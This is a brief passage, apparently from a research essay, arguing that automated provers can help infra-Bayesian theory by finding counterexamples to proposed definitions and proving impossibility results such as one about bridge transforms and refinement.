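Provers can still help by ruling out candidate definitions. The counterexamples in *Infra-Bayesian Logic* are short, as is the earlier one about the conservative transform and refinement. A prover could look for similar counterexamples as soon as someone proposes a definition, and could sometimes prove that no definition meets a list of requirements. We already know that no admissible bridge transform can both respect refinement and let an agent be certain that a program isn't running. A prover can't settle which of the two to give up, because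 that depends on what we want the theory for.
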